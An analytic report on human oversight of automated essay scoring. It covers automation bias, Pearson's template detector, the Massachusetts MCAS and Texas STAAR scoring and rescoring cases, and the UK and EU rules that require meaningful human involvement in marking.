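Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Suppose an examiner would give an essay 72, a First, but the scoring engine pulls every essay's score towards 60, keeping only six tenths of the distance, and gives it 67.2. If the examiner sees that score and moves halfway towards it, she will give the essay 69.6, just below a First. The machine's bias will have changed the result even though she read the essay and used her judgement.

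Anchoring also distorts the evidence of the engine's accuracy. The gap between the examiner's mark and the engine's was 4.8 points before she saw the engine's mark and 2.4 afterwards. A university that measures agreement only after showing examiners the engine's marks will conclude that the engine is twice as accurate as it is.

Little direct evidence shows how much this affects essay markers, so OPRAISE calls for research on it. In medicine, the effect can be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to about 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Essays may be different, because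 no mark is as clearly right as a diagnosis can be. That could make anchoring worse, since an unsure marker has less reason to insist on her own mark.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than markers would use now.

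Combining an examiner's marks with an engine's is difficult. Suppose the examiner marks 85 per cent of scripts correctly and the engine 90 per cent, with unrelated errors. Only the examiner is right on 8.5 per cent of the scripts, and only the engine on 13.5 per cent. If she guesses which mark is right in these cases, 87.5 per cent of the final marks are correct, which is better than her own marks but worse than the engine's. To beat the engine, she has to choose correctly in more than 61 per cent of these cases. She therefore needs to know when the engine tends to be wrong, which she can't learn from its score alone.

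Examiners can record their own mark before they see the machine's, as they do in the hidden-marker arrangement. If they have to see the machine's mark first, the board can plant deliberately wrong marks on some scripts and measure how often examiners correct them. If an examiner corrects 25 of 50 planted errors, her correction rate is about 50%, give or take 14 percentage points, and the board knows that the number of remaining errors is closer to 700 than to 400. The board must remove the planted marks before it releases the results.

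### Pearson's review of spoken answers

*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes in detail how Pearson deals with memorised templates in the Pearson Test of English. Pearson owns the test, so this is a company's account of its own product.

Since 2022, a detector has scored each answer to certain tasks from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to consist largely of memorised text. In the first stage, any answer above a threshold automatically got a mark of 0. Before introducing this, Pearson had two people judge 2,000 essays without seeing the detector's scores. Of the 1,530 essays they agreed on, the detector had flagged 16 that neither person had.

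Pearson then reviewed the 16 essays again and decided that the detector had been right about every one, because each contained a lot of text from known templates. That may well be correct, since people often miss templates they haven't seen before. But Pearson overruled two independent raters in all 16 cases, and reviewed only essays the detector had already flagged. The review would have been more convincing if Pearson had mixed the 16 with unflagged essays and given new raters the template library without the flags.

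The 16 essays are 1 per cent of those on which the raters agreed. But a candidate whose essay has been flagged needs to know the share of flagged essays that were honest. If the detector had flagged 160 of the essays on which the raters agreed, and 16 of those flags were mistakes, that share would have been one in ten.

In 2024 Pearson added human raters for two speaking tasks, in which candidates describe an image or retell a lecture. A person now scores the content of each answer alongside the machine. The rater sees a label reading "significant", "some" or "little to no" evidence of gaming, Pearson's word for strategies such as memorised answers. The raters had asked for simple labels instead of a detailed report. If the two content scores differ at all, a senior rater decides.

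This has the program recognise templates and the person judge whether the candidate has answered the question, which is what each does best. It also covers the unclear cases, where the automatic penalty was too blunt. How much the labels influence the raters is still unknown. In a field test with 998 test-takers, speaking scores with and without the human raters correlated at 0.95, but those raters couldn't see the labels.

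Hughes and Clesham also say that the detector will learn from the raters' judgements. If a rater calls an answer memorised mainly because the detector labelled it that way, the next version of the detector will learn from the previous version's label. Agreement between raters and detector will then rise without either becoming more accurate. Pearson could avoid this by hiding the label on a random share of answers and training the detector only on those.

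### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

In Massachusetts, an engine scores the essays in the state tests, known as MCAS, and people rescore 10 per cent of them as a check. In 2025 about 1,400 of 750,000 essays got the wrong score because of what the state called a temporary technical issue. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state learned of the problem after a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't match their essays.

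Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, read three of the essays herself. Two of the scores seemed to be off by one or two points. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state says the problem was resolved in early August.

The state said the effect averaged one or two students in each of the 145 affected districts, but 1,400 essays works out to nearly ten per district.

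The human check didn't catch the fault first, possibly because there were too few faulty scores to change the overall agreement figure. If the 10 per cent were a random sample, about 140 of the 75,000 essays that people checked should have had faulty scores. If people and the engine normally differ on a fifth of essays, there would have been 15,000 disagreements anyway. A search for extreme gaps, such as a 0 from the engine and a 6 from a person, would have had a much better chance of finding the fault. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking a tenth of the essays may not be enough for high-stakes results, but a larger sample would have the same weakness if nobody looked at the individual gaps.

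The teacher succeeded because she knew what her pupils could do, and because the state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. This safeguard mostly catches scores that are too low, since a teacher is more likely to question a 0 for a good writer than a 6 for a weak one.

### Rescoring in Texas

Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a more elaborate system for STAAR, the state's school test. The engine scores every written answer in English, and at least 25 per cent then go to trained people. Some are sent because the engine's score has low confidence, often when an answer is on the border between two marks. Others are sent because they are unusual, for example mostly duplicated text or words that weren't in the engine's training data. Whenever a person scores an answer, the person's score counts. People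 score all the answers in Spanish.

This approach combines sorting by uncertainty with a regular human check. Human judgement stays in charge of the quarter of answers that people score, because the human score is the one that counts. A human reads the remaining three quarters only if someone asks for a rescore.

The system became controversial almost immediately. WFAA, a local television station, reported that the share of Dallas fifth-graders who scored zero on the long written answer rose from 25 to 49 per cent in the first year. The state replied that this didn't look like a grading error, since zeros had become rarer in some grades statewide. The test had also just changed.

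Districts then sent thousands of tests to be rescored by people. The figures come from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025):

| Sent for rescoring | Number | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | About 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small rural district, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
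| All Texas reading tests, 2025 (by late July) | About 21,600 | 28% |

These are not error rates, because districts choose which tests to send and naturally pick those that look too low. Scores also can't fall on review. Two equally good markers might differ on half of all scripts, with the second higher as often as lower. If the second marker's score counts only when it is higher, a quarter of the scores will rise even though neither marker is biased.

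It is just as misleading to compare the raised scores with all the tests, as state officials did when they stressed how few had risen. Scores on about 6,200 of more than 3 million reading tests changed, or 0.2 per cent, but nobody rescored most of the others, so the percentage doesn't show how many of them were scored wrongly.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Scores rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale in nearly 40 per cent of the cases Dallas submitted, and about 70 per cent of rescored third-grade tests rose statewide. Careful selection could explain why so many scores rose, particularly if districts sent in zeros, which can only go up, but it doesn't explain why the first scores were so far off.

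A group of districts sued the state, partly over the automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the machine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". He is correct, but the state could gather better evidence. It could have people rescore random samples of both machine-scored and human-scored answers without seeing the first score, and let the scores go up or down. The state told one superintendent that rescoring requests had involved both kinds of answers, so even the existing records would allow a rough comparison.

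The right to a rescore matters to individual students. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, rescoring raised 22 of the 59 tests submitted, and seven students moved from failing English to passing. But each request costs $50 unless the score changes. At that price, the 65 per cent of Dallas's requests that changed nothing would have cost about $176,000. The school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the fee. Because tests are rescored only on request, the safeguard protects students whose districts have money and staff to spare.

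The scores also affect schools. The Austin Chronicle reports that after Arlington asked for rescores, 38 of its schools received higher scores in December 2025, and some rose by a whole grade, from F to D. The state says it compares the engines with human scorers throughout the scoring period, and if the match isn't good enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy in Austin, told the paper that he doesn't consider the rescores decisive evidence against the engine. He worries more that "people stop checking" over the years.

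In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that a manual review had given about 27,200 students extra credit and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. This is not evidence against the engine, which had scored none of those answers. They were single words, numbers or short phrases that fixed rules had marked wrong, and the state gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" for "first". The review worked well because experts looked at a whole category of answers and nobody had to apply or pay. It covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of 1.7 per cent of them.

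### When review makes marks worse

Human review has drawbacks, as its critics reasonably argue. The e-Assessment Association points out that exams have always needed double marking and statistical checks because human markers are inconsistent too. The Association represents an industry that would gain from more automated marking, but few examiners would dispute the point.

A reviewer can also change marks that were right. In the earlier example of 10,000 scripts, a reviewer might correct half of the wrong marks she meets but wrongly change 6 per cent of the correct ones.

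| Scripts reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct marks spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 flagged | 300 | 84 | 784 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 540 | 1,040 |

Reviewing every script leaves more errors than the 1,000 the board started with. Reviewing only the flagged scripts still helps, because errors are common enough among them that reviewers correct more than they introduce. More human involvement is not always better, and a board that requires it should measure both of these rates.

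The other objection is cost. Texas expected a fully human system to need four to five times as many scorers as before and to cost an extra $15–20 million a year. With the engine, it hired almost 10,000 fewer people than the previous total of about 15,000 and saved about $9.8 million, according to The Austin Chronicle. Rescores also arrive weeks after the school year has ended, by which time some students think they have failed. Williamson accepts that human review is difficult to include without losing the efficiency that made automation attractive.

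However, Williamson and OPRAISE both warn that people who mark less will lose some of their skill at it. OPRAISE adds that once a university has moved its staff and money elsewhere, it may struggle to collect good human marks or return to human marking. Every arrangement here relies on competent human markers, if only to check the engine, so an exam board can't cut them entirely to save money.

The sensible compromise is to give exams more human review than practice essays, which need little. Exams need hidden human marks on a random sample, careful review of flagged scripts, and a free rescore for any student near a pass mark. The amount of rescoring work depends on how many students are near the mark, but a small error does the most harm to those students.

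### The rules in force

In England, AI may not be the only marker of a regulated qualification such as a GCSE or A level. In *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, the awarding body Gateway Qualifications traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway notes that the rule also applies when a school or college does the marking.

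Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) adds that AI marks may be biased or inaccurate, and that nobody may be able to explain them reliably to a student who challenges her result. Ofqual thinks AI is promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It doesn't rule out a change, but says the case for AI marking has to be made separately for each kind of exam, since marking maths is very different from marking English.

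Ofqual (2024) bases its approach to AI on five objectives: fairness for students, valid qualifications, security, public confidence and room for innovation. It published an update in July 2026, but said in its notice, reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that "our regulatory approach remains the same". *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a speech that month in which Bauckham said that AI could cut costs and increase accuracy in the exam system, but that it was not as good at marking as enthusiasts claimed and that "we must remain in charge".

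The rule against a sole AI marker doesn't specify how much a person must do, which Williamson calls a key regulatory question. She also argues that the evidence required should increase with the stakes of the exam and the AI's influence on the result, so an AI that only checks human marking needs less evidence than one that is the primary marker. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from another awarding body, makes assessors fully accountable for their marks and requires them to evaluate the AI's output critically. Holding a named person accountable doesn't show whether they had time to read the essay.

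The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such systems effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, after a new law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

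The Act exempts some systems that only detect deviations from earlier human decisions and don't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Its preamble gives the example of a program that checks afterwards whether a teacher departed from her usual grading pattern. An engine that marks first would not qualify for this exemption, but a hidden second marker might, depending on how it works.

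Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Failing a degree would probably count as such an effect. Where an exception applies because of a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. OPRAISE says that Article 22 gives students a right to an explanation, but that goes beyond the article's wording. The right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions is in a different article.

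Having a token human reviewer may not satisfy this law. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score when deciding. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. It allows more automated decisions but treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

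OPRAISE adds that an engine that reacts strongly to language may affect some groups of students more than others, which matters because universities have duties under the Equality Act. It also predicts that universities will have to revise their appeal procedures. An appeal against a machine's mark should go to someone who reads the essay without seeing that mark, because seeing it would pull the second mark towards the first.
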